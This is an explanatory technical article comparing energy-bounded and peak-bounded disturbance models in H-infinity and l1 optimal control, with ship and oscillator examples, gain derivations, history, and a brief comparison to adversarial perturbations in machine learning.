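# Energy-bounded and peak-bounded disturbances in worst-case design, from control theory to adversarial machine learning

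## What does it mean to bound a disturbance by its energy or by its peak?

In worst-case design, an engineer fixes a set of possible disturbances and then looks for the system that performs best against the most harmful of them. A disturbance is an unwanted input that the designer does not choose and cannot predict, such as wind on an aircraft or a fluctuation in a power supply. Control theory, the mathematics of making machines and processes behave as intended, has two well-developed ways to fix the set. H-infinity control limits a disturbance's total energy over all time. L1 optimal control (l1 when time runs in discrete steps) limits its size at each instant. Machine learning researchers make a similar choice when they decide how far an attacker may alter an image or a robot's sensor readings, and they often use the same two measures, energy and peak.

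### A ship on course

Suppose a ship has to hold a compass heading in wind and waves. The ship, including its rudder, is the plant, the control engineer's word for any object under control. The autopilot is the controller, which compares the compass reading with the ordered heading and moves the rudder. The disturbance, w, is the push from wind and waves. The regulated output, z, is the heading error, which the autopilot should keep small. The ship and autopilot form a feedback loop because rudder movements change the heading and the new heading changes the next rudder movement.

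The autopilot's design determines how a given push turns into heading error, but it has no effect on the wind. A real design has more inputs and outputs than this one. In *Feedback Control Theory*, Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990) count commands and sensor noise among the outside inputs. Their outputs include any actuator signal that must stay within limits, such as the ship's rudder angle.

### The size of a signal

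A signal is a quantity that varies over time, here w(k) and z(k) at steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. To speak of a small error or a bounded push, a designer needs one number for the size of a whole signal, and a norm supplies it. A norm is never negative, is zero only for the signal that is always zero, and doubles when the signal doubles. The norm of a sum of two signals never exceeds the sum of their norms. Two norms matter most here:

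energy norm: ‖w‖₂ = √( w(0)² + w(1)² + w(2)² + … )

peak norm: ‖w‖∞ = the largest value that |w(k)| ever takes

In continuous time, an integral replaces the sum. Mathematicians write L2 and L-infinity for the continuous-time versions, and l2 and l-infinity for the discrete-time ones. The energy of a signal is the square of its energy norm. The term "energy" comes from electricity, where the square of the current through a one-ohm resistor is the power it dissipates, and power added up over time is energy. For the ship, the "energy" of the wind's push is the sum of its squared values and need not equal any physical energy.

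A push of 1 unit that lasts four steps has energy 4, energy norm 2 and peak norm 1. A push of 2 units that lasts one step has the same energy norm but twice the peak. Guarding against every disturbance with energy norm at most 2 therefore covers both pushes, while guarding against every disturbance with peak norm at most 1 covers only the first.

The right norm for a problem depends on which feature of the signal causes harm. In examples from Doyle and colleagues, an airliner's vertical acceleration has to stay below a fixed value for passengers' comfort, which is a limit on its peak, whereas an audio amplifier's fidelity depends on the power of the noise.

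### From push to heading error

Suppose the autopilot removes a fifth of the remaining heading error z at every step, so that z(k) = 0.8 z(k − 1) + w(k), where w is the disturbance. After a single unit push, the error is 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on towards zero. This sequence, the output after one unit pulse at the input, is called the impulse response and written g.

For a linear time-invariant system the impulse response determines everything else. Linear means that the response to two pushes together is the sum of the responses to each. Time-invariant means that the same push has the same effect whenever it comes. Any disturbance is a string of pulses of various sizes, so the output is a sum of scaled and delayed copies of g:

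z(k) = g(0) w(k) + g(1) w(k − 1) + g(2) w(k − 2) + …

This operation is convolution. With a unit push at step 0 and another at step 1, the error at step 1 is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8.

The frequency response is another way to describe the same system. If the push is a regular wave, the heading error settles into a wave of the same frequency, with its height multiplied by a factor that depends on the frequency. The frequency response gives this factor for every frequency, along with how far the error wave lags behind the push. Under the autopilot above, the factor is almost 5 for a swell so slow that the push hardly changes from step to step, and about 0.56 for a push that reverses at every step.

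A system is stable when every bounded disturbance produces a bounded output. If the autopilot had made the error grow by a tenth at each step, one push would have produced errors of 1, 1.1, 1.21 and so on without limit. In a feedback loop, checking one output against one input is not enough. Doyle and colleagues construct a loop whose output stays bounded for every bounded command but diverges under a disturbance, because the controller cancels an unstable part of the plant only in the algebra. They therefore require all the signals in the loop to stay bounded.

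A system's gain is the largest ratio of output norm to input norm over all nonzero disturbances (strictly, the least upper bound, since no disturbance need attain it). The energy gain uses the energy norm for both signals, and the peak gain uses the peak norm for both. The two norms can also differ, as in the energy-to-peak gain, which is the largest output peak that a disturbance of unit energy norm can cause. Multiplying the gain by a bound on the disturbance's norm gives a guaranteed bound on the output's norm. For example, if the peak gain from push to heading error is 5 and the push never exceeds 2 units, the error never exceeds 10.

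### The minimax problem

Write K for the controller and W for the set of disturbances. The worst-case design problem is then

minimise over K the maximum over w in W of ‖z‖,

where K ranges over the controllers that keep the loop stable and z is the error that K and w produce together. The inner maximum gives each candidate autopilot a score, the worst error it can suffer. The designer takes the autopilot with the lowest score. In H-infinity control W contains every w with ‖w‖₂ at most some radius, and the score is the energy norm of z. In l1 control W contains every w with ‖w‖∞ at most some radius, and the score is the peak norm of z. If the system starts at rest and the controller is linear, the radius makes no difference to the choice, since doubling it doubles every candidate's score. The best linear controller is simply the one with the smallest gain.

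Worst-case optimisation can naturally be read as a game between the designer and an opponent who picks w. Kwakernaak (1993), in *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization*, gives this as the reason much of the theory uses the language of differential games. The game also shows a difference between the two bounds. Mannini and Rawlings (2026), in *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A*, write the energy-bounded problem as a sequence of alternating moves in which any energy the disturbance uses at one step is no longer available later. If the total energy is 4, a push of 1 now leaves 3 for the rest of the voyage. Under a peak bound, each step has its own limit, which earlier pushes do not reduce.

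Mannini and Rawlings (2026), in *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator II*, take this as an argument for bounds at each step. They argue that weather and sensor noise have no knowledge of what has already happened and do not ration a budget to do the most harm. They are right that the budget ties the steps together artificially. But their remark about knowledge applies to both games, because even in their solution for step-by-step bounds, the worst disturbance depends on the current state of the system, which depends on all the earlier disturbances. Both guarantees hold for every member of W, whether or not an opponent selects the worst one.

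The bound on the disturbance w and the measure of the output z are separate choices. Their step-by-step problem, for example, limits the disturbance at each step, as l1 control does, but measures performance by the summed squares of the state and the control, as H-infinity control does.

### How this differs from random noise

The older and still very common alternative treats the disturbance as random, with statistics the designer knows. For the ship, these would be a probability distribution for the push of the waves and a spectrum, which gives the average power of the push at each frequency. The designer then minimises an average, such as the expected squared heading error. H2 control is the standard version of this approach.

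Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, objected that designers often do not have a single known spectrum. In audio engineering, for example, the disturbance is often a narrow-band signal that may lie anywhere between 20 and 20,000 hertz. A single wide-band spectrum over that range describes the signal poorly, and methods built for one known spectrum cannot handle a set of possible spectra. The ship's designer may likewise have no trustworthy distribution for the gusts on a given route, though Doyle and colleagues think it reasonable to bound the amplitudes and frequencies of gusts and waves "with some degree of confidence".

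A worst-case guarantee involves no probabilities. It holds for every disturbance in W, however rare, but does not apply to disturbances outside W. A design for random noise does well on average if the statistics are right, but it does not limit how bad a particular voyage can be. Neither model contains the other. Gaussian noise, the usual random model, has no largest possible value, so over a long enough time it exceeds any fixed peak bound.

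A controller designed for the worst disturbances tends to perform less well under ordinary ones. Rawlings and Mannini (2025), in *Optimal feedback solutions to the disturbance attenuation regulator*, compared a worst-case controller with the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller that minimises a sum of squares without treating the disturbance as an opponent. They simulated a car's suspension under bumps, ramps and vibration from the road, and a chemical reactor under changes in its feed. The linear-quadratic regulator did better in about 70 percent of the cases in both systems. Designers can use this result to judge what to expect most of the time, but it is not a fair test of a controller meant to limit the damage in the few bad cases.

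### What the names refer to

H-infinity control and l1 control are each named after the norm of the system that the designer minimises, not the norm of the disturbance. The names are easy to confuse because H-infinity control protects against disturbances with a bounded L2 norm, and l1 control against disturbances with a bounded l-infinity norm.

| | H-infinity control | L1 or l1 optimal control |
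|---|---|---|
| Bound on the disturbance | energy norm (L2 or l2) | peak norm (L-infinity or l-infinity) |
| Measure of the output | energy norm | peak norm |
| Gain the designer minimises | energy gain | peak gain |
| Equal to this norm of the system | highest point of the frequency response (H-infinity norm) | summed or integrated absolute value of the impulse response (L1 or l1 norm) |

The H stands for G. H. Hardy, who introduced the family of function spaces that includes H-infinity. Kwakernaak calls the name "somewhat unfortunate". The infinity refers to a maximum over frequencies, whereas the infinity in L-infinity refers to a maximum over time. The 1 in l1 refers to the sum of the absolute values of the impulse response, and l1 control doesn't limit the corresponding sum for the disturbance.

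Pearson and Boyd (1987), in *Design of l1 Optimal Controllers*, distinguish a system's peak gain, which the l1 norm determines, from its RMS gain, which the H-infinity norm determines. The RMS (root mean square) of a signal is the square root of its average power, and a system's RMS gain equals its energy gain. The word "peak" can also be confusing here, because engineers use it for the peak of a frequency response, which is the energy gain and not the peak gain. In general, the peak gain of a system with one input and one output is at least as large as its energy gain. For the simple autopilot above, both happen to be 5.

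In L1 adaptive control, which Chengyu Cao and Naira Hovakimyan introduced in 2006, the controller keeps re-estimating unknown features of the plant while it runs. "L1" refers to a condition on an L1 norm that guarantees stability during this process. The method does not search for the controller with the smallest peak gain.

### Origins

In the 1940s the Soviet researcher Bulgakov asked how far a system can stray from its target when its input is bounded at each step. In the early 1960s Gadzhiev and Stikhin turned such questions into games against a controller, Gadzhiev with an energy bound and Stikhin with a bound at each step. A NASA memorandum of the 1960s, Carter's *A Worst Disturbance Design Criterion in the Theory of Analytical Control Systems*, already solved an energy-bounded minimax problem with a Riccati equation, the matrix equation that control engineers use for the linear-quadratic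 regulator. Two papers in the February 1968 issue of *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* then treated uncertainty as membership in a set. In *A minimax control problem for sampled linear systems*, Witsenhausen defined the guaranteed performance of a control law as its maximum cost over all admissible disturbances and sought the law that minimizes this maximum. In *Recursive state estimation*, Schweppe considered how to track an evasive target, assuming only a bound on the magnitude or energy of the unknown inputs. His algorithm computes an ellipsoid that always contains the target's true state, instead of a single point. In October 1968 Witsenhausen's *Sets of possible states of linear systems given perturbed observations* studied the exact set of states compatible with a record of measurements when each disturbance lies in a known convex set.

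Progress on the control problem then slowed, partly because, as Witsenhausen had noticed in 1968, "a global minimax need not be a local minimax", so a search by small improvements can miss the answer. Zames revived the subject by restating the energy-bounded problem in terms of frequency responses, first in a 1979 conference paper and then in the 1981 journal article that founded H-infinity control. M. Vidyasagar posed the peak-bounded counterpart in 1986, with disturbances that may last forever but must stay within a fixed size. That June, Dahleh and Pearson (1986), in *l1-Optimal-Feedback Controllers for Discrete-Time Systems*, gave a complete solution for discrete-time systems with one input and one output. Their method finds the smallest achievable norm with a linear program, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, and then finds an optimal controller, whenever one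 exists, by solving a set of linear equations. Dahleh and Pearson (1987), in *l^{1}-optimal feedback controllers for MIMO discrete-time systems*, extended the method to systems with several inputs and outputs.

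## Which disturbances does each bound admit, and which does it leave out?

The table applies an energy bound of 10 and a peak bound of 1 to eight disturbances. The first six are in discrete time, and the last two are in continuous time, measured in seconds.

| Disturbance | Energy norm | Peak norm | Within the energy bound of 10? | Within the peak bound of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset of 1, for ever | infinite | 1 | no | yes |
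| Endless sinusoid of amplitude 1 | infinite | 1 | no | yes |
| Single pulse of size 10 | 10 | 10 | yes | no |
| Decaying transient 1, 0.8, 0.64, … | 1.67 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Burst of size 1 for 100 steps, then silence | 10 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Burst of size 1 for 10,000 steps, then silence | 100 | 1 | no | yes |
| Spike of height 100 lasting 0.0001 seconds | 1 | 100 | yes | no |
| Endless train of ever taller, ever narrower spikes | 0.74 | infinite | yes | no |

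Raising the energy bound to 100 would admit the longer burst. No finite energy bound admits the constant offset or the sinusoid, because their energy keeps growing for as long as they last. Likewise, no finite peak bound admits the spike train.

### Discrete and continuous time

In discrete time, every disturbance with finite energy is also bounded. The energy is a sum of squares, and the square of the largest value is one of the terms, so

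‖w‖∞ ≤ ‖w‖₂.

The converse fails, as the constant offset shows.

A discrete-time disturbance with finite energy must also fade to zero. If the energy is E, the disturbance can reach size c at no more than E/c² steps, since each such step adds at least c² to the energy. With an energy of 100, it can reach size 1 at no more than 100 steps and size 0.1 at no more than 10,000. This limit is finite for every positive c, so the disturbance must eventually stay below any given positive level. But a disturbance can fade to zero and still have infinite energy. The sequence 1, 1/√2, 1/√3, … does, because its squares, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, add up to infinity.

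In continuous time, neither class contains the other. The proof above fails because the value at a single instant adds nothing to an integral. Shortening a spike to a quarter of its duration lets it be twice as tall with the same energy. The spike train in the table comes from Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*. Its spikes are triangles centred on the whole seconds, and the one at second k has height k and a base of 1/k⁴. That spike has energy 1/(3k²), so the whole train has energy of about 0.55, although the heights grow without limit.

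A continuous-time disturbance with finite energy still fades in a weaker sense, because the total time it spends at size c or above is at most E/c², even if it keeps returning there. Writers on the subject therefore tend to qualify their descriptions. Partington (2010), in *Spaces of persistent signals*, says that finite-energy signals "die away in some sense", and *New Dualities in Linear Systems and Optimal Output Control under Bounded Disturbances* (2023) calls energy-bounded disturbances "essentially decaying". If the derivative of the disturbance also has finite energy, the disturbance does tend to zero, as Dahleh and colleagues point out. Doyle and colleagues prove that a bounded disturbance has finite energy if the integral of its absolute value is finite, because w² is never more than the peak times |w|.

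### A limited number of steps

Real systems run for a limited time. Over T discrete steps, both norms of a bounded disturbance are finite, and

‖w‖∞ ≤ ‖w‖₂ ≤ √T ‖w‖∞.

The second inequality holds because each of the T squares is at most the square of the peak. The energy norm equals the upper limit when the disturbance stays at its peak size throughout, and the lower limit when the disturbance is a single pulse. A constant disturbance of size 1 over 10,000 steps therefore has the same energy norm, 100, as a single pulse of size 100.

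Geometrically, a disturbance over T steps is a point in a space of T dimensions. The disturbances with peak norm at most 1 fill a cube, those with energy norm at most 1 fill a sphere inside it, and the corners of the cube lie √T from the centre. (The same holds for images, with the number of pixel values in place of T.)

If the push on the ship never exceeds 1 unit during a voyage of 10,000 steps, the smallest energy ball that contains every possible sequence of pushes has radius 100. That ball also contains a single push of 100 units. The smallest peak ball that contains this energy ball also has radius 100, and it admits a push of 100 units at every step, which has an energy norm of 10,000. In discrete time, a designer can always replace one set with a larger one of the other kind, but the excess grows with the length of the run. In continuous time, a peak bound of 1 over a duration T still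 implies an energy bound of √T, but an energy bound implies no peak bound, because a short enough spike can reach any height without exceeding it.

Li, Kolmanovsky and Chen (2024), in *Data-Driven Predictive Control with Adaptive Disturbance Attenuation for Constrained Systems*, use the conversion to design a controller from recorded data without a known model of the plant. Their method needs a bound on the total energy of the unmeasured disturbances in the recording. If each of these J disturbances has size at most ε, their total energy is at most Jε². For the disturbances that the controller meets in operation, the basic guarantee assumes that the total energy over an infinite future is finite. A limit on the size of each disturbance cannot ensure this, because Jε² grows without bound as J increases.

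### What a designer concedes

An energy bound excludes persistent disturbances, such as a steady current, a fixed sensor bias or power-supply hum, unless the run is short enough for their total energy to stay within the bound. When they are excluded, the design no longer guarantees that the output's energy stays bounded under them. The bound admits short, violent disturbances, such as gusts, without a separate limit on their peak. It therefore also admits a disturbance that delivers all the allowed energy in one step, even where nothing in the ship's surroundings could produce one that large.

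A peak ball suits disturbances about which the designer knows almost nothing except a limit on their size. Boyd and Barratt (1991), in *Linear Controller Design*, call this an "unknown-but-bounded" model and give the example of quantization error, the error from rounding a signal to fixed levels. A compass that displays whole degrees has a rounding error of at most half a degree, however long the voyage. The peak ball admits pushes of full size at every step, including those whose directions follow the most harmful pattern. It leaves out any disturbance that exceeds the limit, even briefly, so a bound of 1 excludes a push of 1.01 units that lasts one step.

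A peak bound is easier to justify for a disturbance that persists. Its radius can come from a data sheet or a weather record, whereas the radius of an energy bound has to grow with how long the disturbance lasts.

### Disturbances that never die out

The disturbance set in H-infinity control contains only signals of finite energy, so it leaves out waves that strike a ship for the whole of a voyage. The guarantee extends beyond this set, however, and H-infinity control can still be useful against such waves.

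The average power of a disturbance that starts at step 0 is

P = the limit, as T grows, of (w(0)² + w(1)² + … + w(T − 1)²) / T,

and its square root is the RMS value. A constant offset of 1 has an RMS value of 1, and a sinusoid of amplitude 1 has about 0.71. A disturbance with finite energy has an RMS value of zero, because a fixed total is divided by an ever longer time. If a disturbance never exceeds M, its RMS value is at most M whenever the limit exists.

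The guarantee extends to endless disturbances because a system's RMS gain equals its energy gain, the H-infinity norm. To see why the two are equal, let γ be the energy gain of a system that starts at rest, and cut the disturbance off after T steps. What remains has finite energy, so the energy of the output is at most γ² times as large. The cut made no difference to the first T outputs, since they depend only on the first T inputs. Hence, for every T,

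z(0)² + … + z(T − 1)² ≤ γ² (w(0)² + … + w(T − 1)²).

Dividing both sides by T and letting T grow gives the same inequality for average power. A sinusoid at the frequency that the system amplifies most reaches the ratio γ. Doyle and colleagues get the same result from spectra, because the system multiplies the power at each frequency by the square of its frequency response. The autopilot with an energy gain of 5 therefore keeps the RMS heading error at or below 5 under any push that never exceeds 1 and has a well-defined average power, even if the push never ends.

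The peak of the error remains uncontrolled. A temporary error has no effect on an average over infinite time, so a heading error of 90 degrees that lasts an hour and then vanishes has an average power of zero. Average power can also be zero when peaks recur and keep growing. In an example from Doyle and colleagues, a signal jumps to height k at time k for a duration of 1/k³, which gives it zero average power but infinite energy and unlimited peaks. The inequality for finite T also permits large peaks. With γ = 5 and a push of 1 unit for 10,000 steps, it limits the error's energy norm to 500, which still permits an error of 500 units on a single step. This autopilot's peak gain, also 5, rules out such an error, but the peak gain has to be calculated separately. Boyd and Barratt describe an electronic filter that never raises the RMS value of a signal but can drive its amplifier past its voltage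 limit even when the input stays within that limit.

Average power also has technical problems. Neither it nor the RMS value is a norm, since both are zero for a single pulse. More awkwardly, the limit that defines average power may not exist. For example, a disturbance could equal 1 between seconds 1 and 2, 4 and 8, 16 and 32 and so on, and be zero the rest of the time. Its power, averaged from the start to the present, would continue to swing between about one third and two thirds without settling.

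The sum of two signals with well-defined power may not have a well-defined power itself. Suppose the first signal is a constant 1, and the second is 1 during the intervals just listed and −1 outside them. Both have an average power of 1. Their sum switches between 2 and 0, and its running average power keeps swinging between about 4/3 and 8/3. The power signals used in robust control therefore do not form a vector space, as Zhang and Meng (2006) put it in *C\*-algebra of strong limit power functions*.

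Boyd and Barratt avoid this problem by replacing the limit with the highest level to which the running average keeps returning, which always exists, though some of the usual formulas then fail. Mäkilä, Partington and Norlander (1997), in *Bounded power signal spaces*, found that for a large class of stable systems, the power gain equals the H-infinity norm in each of several properly constructed spaces of bounded-power signals. When time extends infinitely into the past as well as the future, this result fails, and a finite H-infinity norm no longer guarantees a finite power gain. The proof above relied on a first step at which the system was at rest. Every real controller has such a step, so the failure is more a problem with the definitions than a practical one.

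### Removing implausible disturbances

Both balls contain disturbances that nature is unlikely to produce, such as a swell that pushes the ship at full strength to port and to starboard at alternate steps. A weighting filter can remove many of them. The designer picks a stable filter and takes as the disturbance set everything that comes out of it when the input v ranges over an ordinary ball. Suppose the filter is

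w(k) = 0.9 w(k − 1) + 0.1 v(k).

The filter passes slow inputs almost unchanged and reduces an input that alternates at every step to one nineteenth of its size. If v has bounded energy, a given amount of energy in w requires 361 times as much energy in v near the alternating frequency as at the lowest frequencies. If v has a peak of at most 1 and the filter starts from zero, w never exceeds 1 and never changes by more than 0.2 in one step. The peak-bounded theory included such filters from the beginning. *Optimal rejection of persistent bounded disturbances* (Vidyasagar, 1986) posed the problem for disturbances that a stable system generates from an arbitrary input of unit amplitude.

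Passing an energy-bounded disturbance through a stable filter cannot produce one that never dies out, because the filter's output has finite energy whenever its input does. A running sum, w(k) = w(k − 1) + v(k), would turn a single pulse into a permanent offset, but it is not stable. Replacing w(k − 1) with 0.999 w(k − 1) makes it stable. The offset from one pulse then takes about 700 steps to halve, so over a voyage of a few hundred steps it is close to a constant push.

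Rate limits act more directly. In an example from Doyle and colleagues, the outside temperature that a house thermostat has to cope with "varies slowly within bounds", which limits both its rate of change and its peak. A rate limit cannot replace the peak bound, because a constant offset satisfies it at any size. In continuous time, however, adding a rate limit to an energy bound does rule out arbitrarily tall spikes. If a disturbance starts from zero and cannot change faster than D per second, a spike of height h needs time to rise and fall, so its energy is at least 2h³/(3D). With D = 1, the spike of height 100 in the table would need an energy of about 667,000 instead of 1.

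The combination of a peak bound and a rate limit goes back to Birch and Jackson in 1959. *On Computing the Worst-Case Norm of Convolution Systems* (Khaisongkram and Banjerdpongchai, 2005) computes the largest output peak that such a set allows. One of its two methods divides time into short steps, so that both limits become linear constraints and a linear program finds the answer. In the paper's numerical example, with a peak bound of 1 and a rate limit of 1 per second, the largest output is about 1.03. Without the rate limit it would be 1.43, the peak gain of the system. The lower figure is reliable only if the rate limit holds, because the set leaves out any wave that hits the hull faster than D allows.

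A rate limit can also change how two designs compare. Boyd and Barratt tested how the output of one plant responded to commands under two different controllers. When they limited only the size of the commands, the worst output peak under one controller was about three times as large as under the other, but the two peaks were similar when they also limited how fast the commands could change.

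## What is the worst disturbance under each bound, and how much harm does it do?

The worst disturbance depends on the system as well as on the bound. Take a ship that rolls from side to side in waves, with roll angle z and a push w from the waves:

z″ + 0.2 z′ + z = w.

This is a lightly damped oscillator. Its natural frequency is 1 radian per second, so a full swing lasts about 6.3 seconds. Its static gain is 1, so a constant push of 1 eventually produces a constant roll of 1. With a damping ratio of 0.1, each swing after a single knock is about 73 percent as large as the previous swing to the other side.

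The table gives the four gains between energy and peak, which Doyle and colleagues prove for continuous time. In discrete time, sums replace the integrals.

| Bound on the disturbance | Measure of the output | Gain | Worst disturbance | Oscillator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| energy | energy | highest point of the frequency response | a long, narrow-band oscillation at the frequency the system amplifies most | 5.03 |
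| peak | peak | integral of the absolute value of g | a push of full size that switches sign with the time-reversed impulse response | 6.39 |
| energy | peak | square root of the integral of g² | a scaled copy of the time-reversed impulse response | 1.58 |
| peak | energy | infinite | any endless oscillation that the system does not block | infinite |

### The largest output at one moment

The two gains that measure the output by its peak have nearly the same derivation. In the convolution sum z(k) = g(0) w(k) + … + g(k) w(0), the system fixes the weights g(i), and the opponent chooses the pushes. If no push may exceed 1 in size, no term can exceed |g(i)|. The opponent reaches this limit in every term by pushing +1 where the weight is positive and −1 where it is negative, which makes the output |g(0)| + |g(1)| + … + |g(k)|. As k grows, this total approaches the l1 norm of g, which is therefore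 the peak gain. The fast gradient sign attack on image classifiers uses the same rule, with a gradient in place of g.

The pattern runs backwards in time because the weight g(i) applies to the push made i steps before the moment of harm. To plan the attack, the opponent must know the impulse response and choose that moment in advance.

Under an energy bound, a push of twice the size costs four times as much, so it no longer pays to push at full strength where the weight is small. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the limit:

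|z(k)| ≤ √( g(0)² + … + g(k)² ) · ‖w‖₂.

The two sides are equal when each push is proportional to its weight, so the worst disturbance is the impulse response reversed in time and scaled to the permitted energy. Geometrically, the opponent maximises the same linear function under both bounds, but the peak bound is a cube, where the maximum lies at a corner, and the energy bound is a ball, where it lies in the direction of the weights.

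For the oscillator, the impulse response is a decaying sine wave that changes sign every 3.16 seconds. The worst peak-bounded disturbance is therefore a full-strength square wave that reverses at the same interval. The worst energy-bounded disturbance is a growing oscillation, with each half-swing about 37 percent larger than the one before, that ends when the roll is largest. If its energy norm is 1, its largest value is about 0.55.

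Boyd and Barratt show that the peak gain is the total of all the rises and falls in the step response, which is the output after a push that starts suddenly and then stays constant. The oscillator's step response climbs from 0 to 1.73, drops to 0.47, climbs to 1.39 and so on. These movements of 1.73, 1.26, 0.92 and so on form a geometric series that adds up to 6.39. A constant push of 1 never rolls the ship beyond 1.73, so switching direction makes the same force almost four times as harmful. The square wave takes ten half-swings, or about 32 seconds, to bring the roll to 96 percent of the 6.39 limit.

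### Why the square wave does 27 percent more harm than a sinusoid

The oscillator's frequency response is highest at 0.99 radians per second, where it multiplies a sinusoid's amplitude by 5.03, and this factor is the oscillator's energy gain. A sinusoid of amplitude 1 at that frequency also satisfies the peak bound, and it produces a roll of 5.03. The worst disturbance under that bound produces a roll of 6.39, 1.27 times as much.

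The ratio is close to 4/π, or 1.273, because that is the amplitude of the largest of the sinusoids that add up to a square wave of height 1. This sinusoid has the same frequency as the square wave. The next largest has three times the frequency and an amplitude of 4/(3π), but the oscillator shrinks it to about an eighth of that, so it hardly affects the roll. The oscillator therefore responds to the square wave almost as it would to a sinusoid with an amplitude of 1.273. A sinusoid that large would break the peak bound, but the square wave stays exactly at the limit the whole time.

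The choice between the two gains therefore matters little for lightly damped systems with a single resonance. The two gains are equal when the impulse response never changes sign, as with the autopilot in the first section, where both were 5. In that case, the worst peak-bounded disturbance is a constant push, which is a sinusoid of zero frequency, and zero is the frequency the system amplifies most.

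### The largest output energy

Parseval's theorem splits the energy of a signal into contributions from each frequency. A linear time-invariant system multiplies the energy at each frequency by the squared magnitude of its frequency response there. If the largest magnitude is γ, the output energy is at most γ² times the input energy.

To come close to this limit, a disturbance needs nearly all its energy near the frequency that the system amplifies most. The narrower a signal's band of frequencies, the longer the signal has to be. The oscillator responds strongly over a band about 0.2 radians per second wide, so the disturbance has to last much longer than half a minute. No disturbance of finite energy reaches 5.03 exactly, because only an endless sinusoid has a single frequency.

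The worst disturbance for output energy therefore has a low amplitude. With an energy norm of 1 spread over 1,000 seconds, the push has an amplitude of about 0.045 and causes a roll of about 0.22. The growing oscillation, with the same energy, causes a roll of 1.58. The energy bound also allows tall spikes. But H-infinity control measures the output by its energy, so it does not treat those spikes as the worst case when choosing a controller.

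A peak bound does not limit the output's energy, because a sinusoidal disturbance that never ends produces a sinusoidal output that never ends, unless the system blocks that frequency. Over T steps, a disturbance with a peak of at most 1 produces an output with an energy norm of at most γ√T.

### What the energy-to-peak gain measures

The oscillator's energy-to-peak gain of 1.58 can't be compared with its energy gain or peak gain, because it depends on the unit of time. An oscillator four times as fast, with the same damping ratio and static gain, has the same energy gain (5.03) and peak gain (6.39), but its energy-to-peak gain doubles to 3.16, because a shorter disturbance can reach a higher peak with the same energy. In an example from Doyle and colleagues, a slow system with a time constant of 10 seconds receives a disturbance with an energy norm of at most 0.4, so its output never exceeds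 0.4/√20, or about 0.09.

The same number is also the energy norm of the output after a single unit pulse, so an engineer can measure it by applying one pulse instead of searching for the worst disturbance. It also equals the H2 norm, which Boyd and Barratt explain is the RMS output under white noise, a random signal with equal power at all frequencies. For a system with one output, a design that minimises the average effect of white noise therefore also minimises the worst peak under an energy bound. *New Dualities in Linear Systems and Optimal Output Control under Bounded Disturbances* notes that with several outputs, the H2 norm adds up the contributions of all of them and is only an upper limit on the energy-to-peak gain.

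*Dual Representations and Proxy Characterization of H_2 Norm for Partial Integral Equations* (2026) applies this classification to systems whose state varies over space as well as time. In that setting, the energy-to-peak gain of a system equals the energy norm of the output of a related "dual" system after an impulse.

### Disturbances bounded in total absolute size

The peak gain also gives the worst case for disturbances that die out quickly. Özbay (1989), in *On L1 optimal control*, considered signals whose absolute values have a finite integral and measured both the disturbance and the output by that integral. The resulting worst-case problem is equivalent to the one for bounded disturbances. This follows in discrete time because each push w(k) adds a copy of g, scaled by w(k), to the output. The sum of the output's absolute values is therefore at most ‖g‖₁ times that of the disturbance,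 and a single pulse reaches this limit.

Özbay gives two cases in which such disturbances arise. In one, a known stable system with an unknown initial state produces the disturbance as it comes to rest, as when liquid in a ship's tank is still sloshing at the start of a voyage. In the other, the disturbance is the response of an unknown stable system to a unit impulse. A controller that minimises the peak gain is thus optimal against both persistent disturbances and these short-lived ones, although the worst disturbances of the two kinds are very different. Boyd and Barratt also find that the peak gain equals the gain in average absolute value, but note that this does not hold for systems with several inputs and outputs.

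### How far apart can the energy gain and the peak gain be?

Boyd and Doyle (1987), in *Comparison of peak and RMS gains for discrete-time systems*, proved that for a system with one input and one output

energy gain ≤ peak gain ≤ (2n + 1) × energy gain,

where n is the system's dimension, the number of state variables needed to summarise its past. The oscillator has two, its position and its velocity. Boyd and Doyle credit the continuous-time version to Gohberg and Doyle.

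The left-hand inequality follows from a sinusoid of peak 1 at the worst frequency, because the output settles into a sinusoid whose amplitude is the energy gain.

The right-hand inequality takes more work. Suppose that a disturbance stops just before step 0 and the system rings on afterwards. The Hankel operator is the mapping from the past disturbance to this later output, as *Linear System Identification via Atomic Norm Regularization* (2012) defines it. One can write it as an infinite matrix whose entry in row i and column j is g(i + j − 1):

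g(1) g(2) g(3) …
g(2) g(3) g(4) …
g(3) g(4) g(5) …

The past can affect the future only through the n state variables, so this matrix has at most n nonzero singular values, which are its gains in n perpendicular directions. None of them exceeds the energy gain γ, because the energy of the ringing is only part of the output energy. The main diagonal contains g(1), g(3), g(5) and so on, and the diagonal next to it contains g(2), g(4), g(6) and so on. For any matrix, the absolute values along one diagonal add up to no more than the sum of the singular values. The two diagonals together therefore give

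|g(1)| + |g(2)| + |g(3)| + … ≤ 2(σ₁ + … + σₙ) ≤ 2nγ.

The only term left to bound is g(0). A unit pulse has energy 1 and its output has energy at least g(0)², so |g(0)| is at most γ. The total is therefore at most (2n + 1)γ.

For the oscillator, the bound of 5 × 5.03, or 25.1, is almost four times the true peak gain. The singular values, 2.76 and 2.26, give a tighter limit of about 10.05, which is twice their sum.

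### A system that preserves energy and nearly triples the peak

The bound cannot be improved for n = 1. Consider the system

z(k) = a z(k − 1) + w(k − 1) − a w(k), with a between −1 and 1.

If λ stands for a delay of one step, its transfer function is (λ − a)/(1 − aλ). Engineers call it an all-pass system because it changes the timing of every sinusoid but not its amplitude. The output has exactly the same energy as the input, so the energy gain is 1. The impulse response is −a, then 1 − a², a(1 − a²), a²(1 − a²) and so on, and its absolute values add up to

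|a| + (1 − a²)/(1 − |a|) = 1 + 2|a|.

With a = 0.9, the peak gain is 2.8. The opponent reaches it by pushing at +1 until the output settles at 1, then switching to −1. At that step the output jumps to 2.8. As a approaches 1, the peak gain approaches 3, the limit for a system with one state variable.

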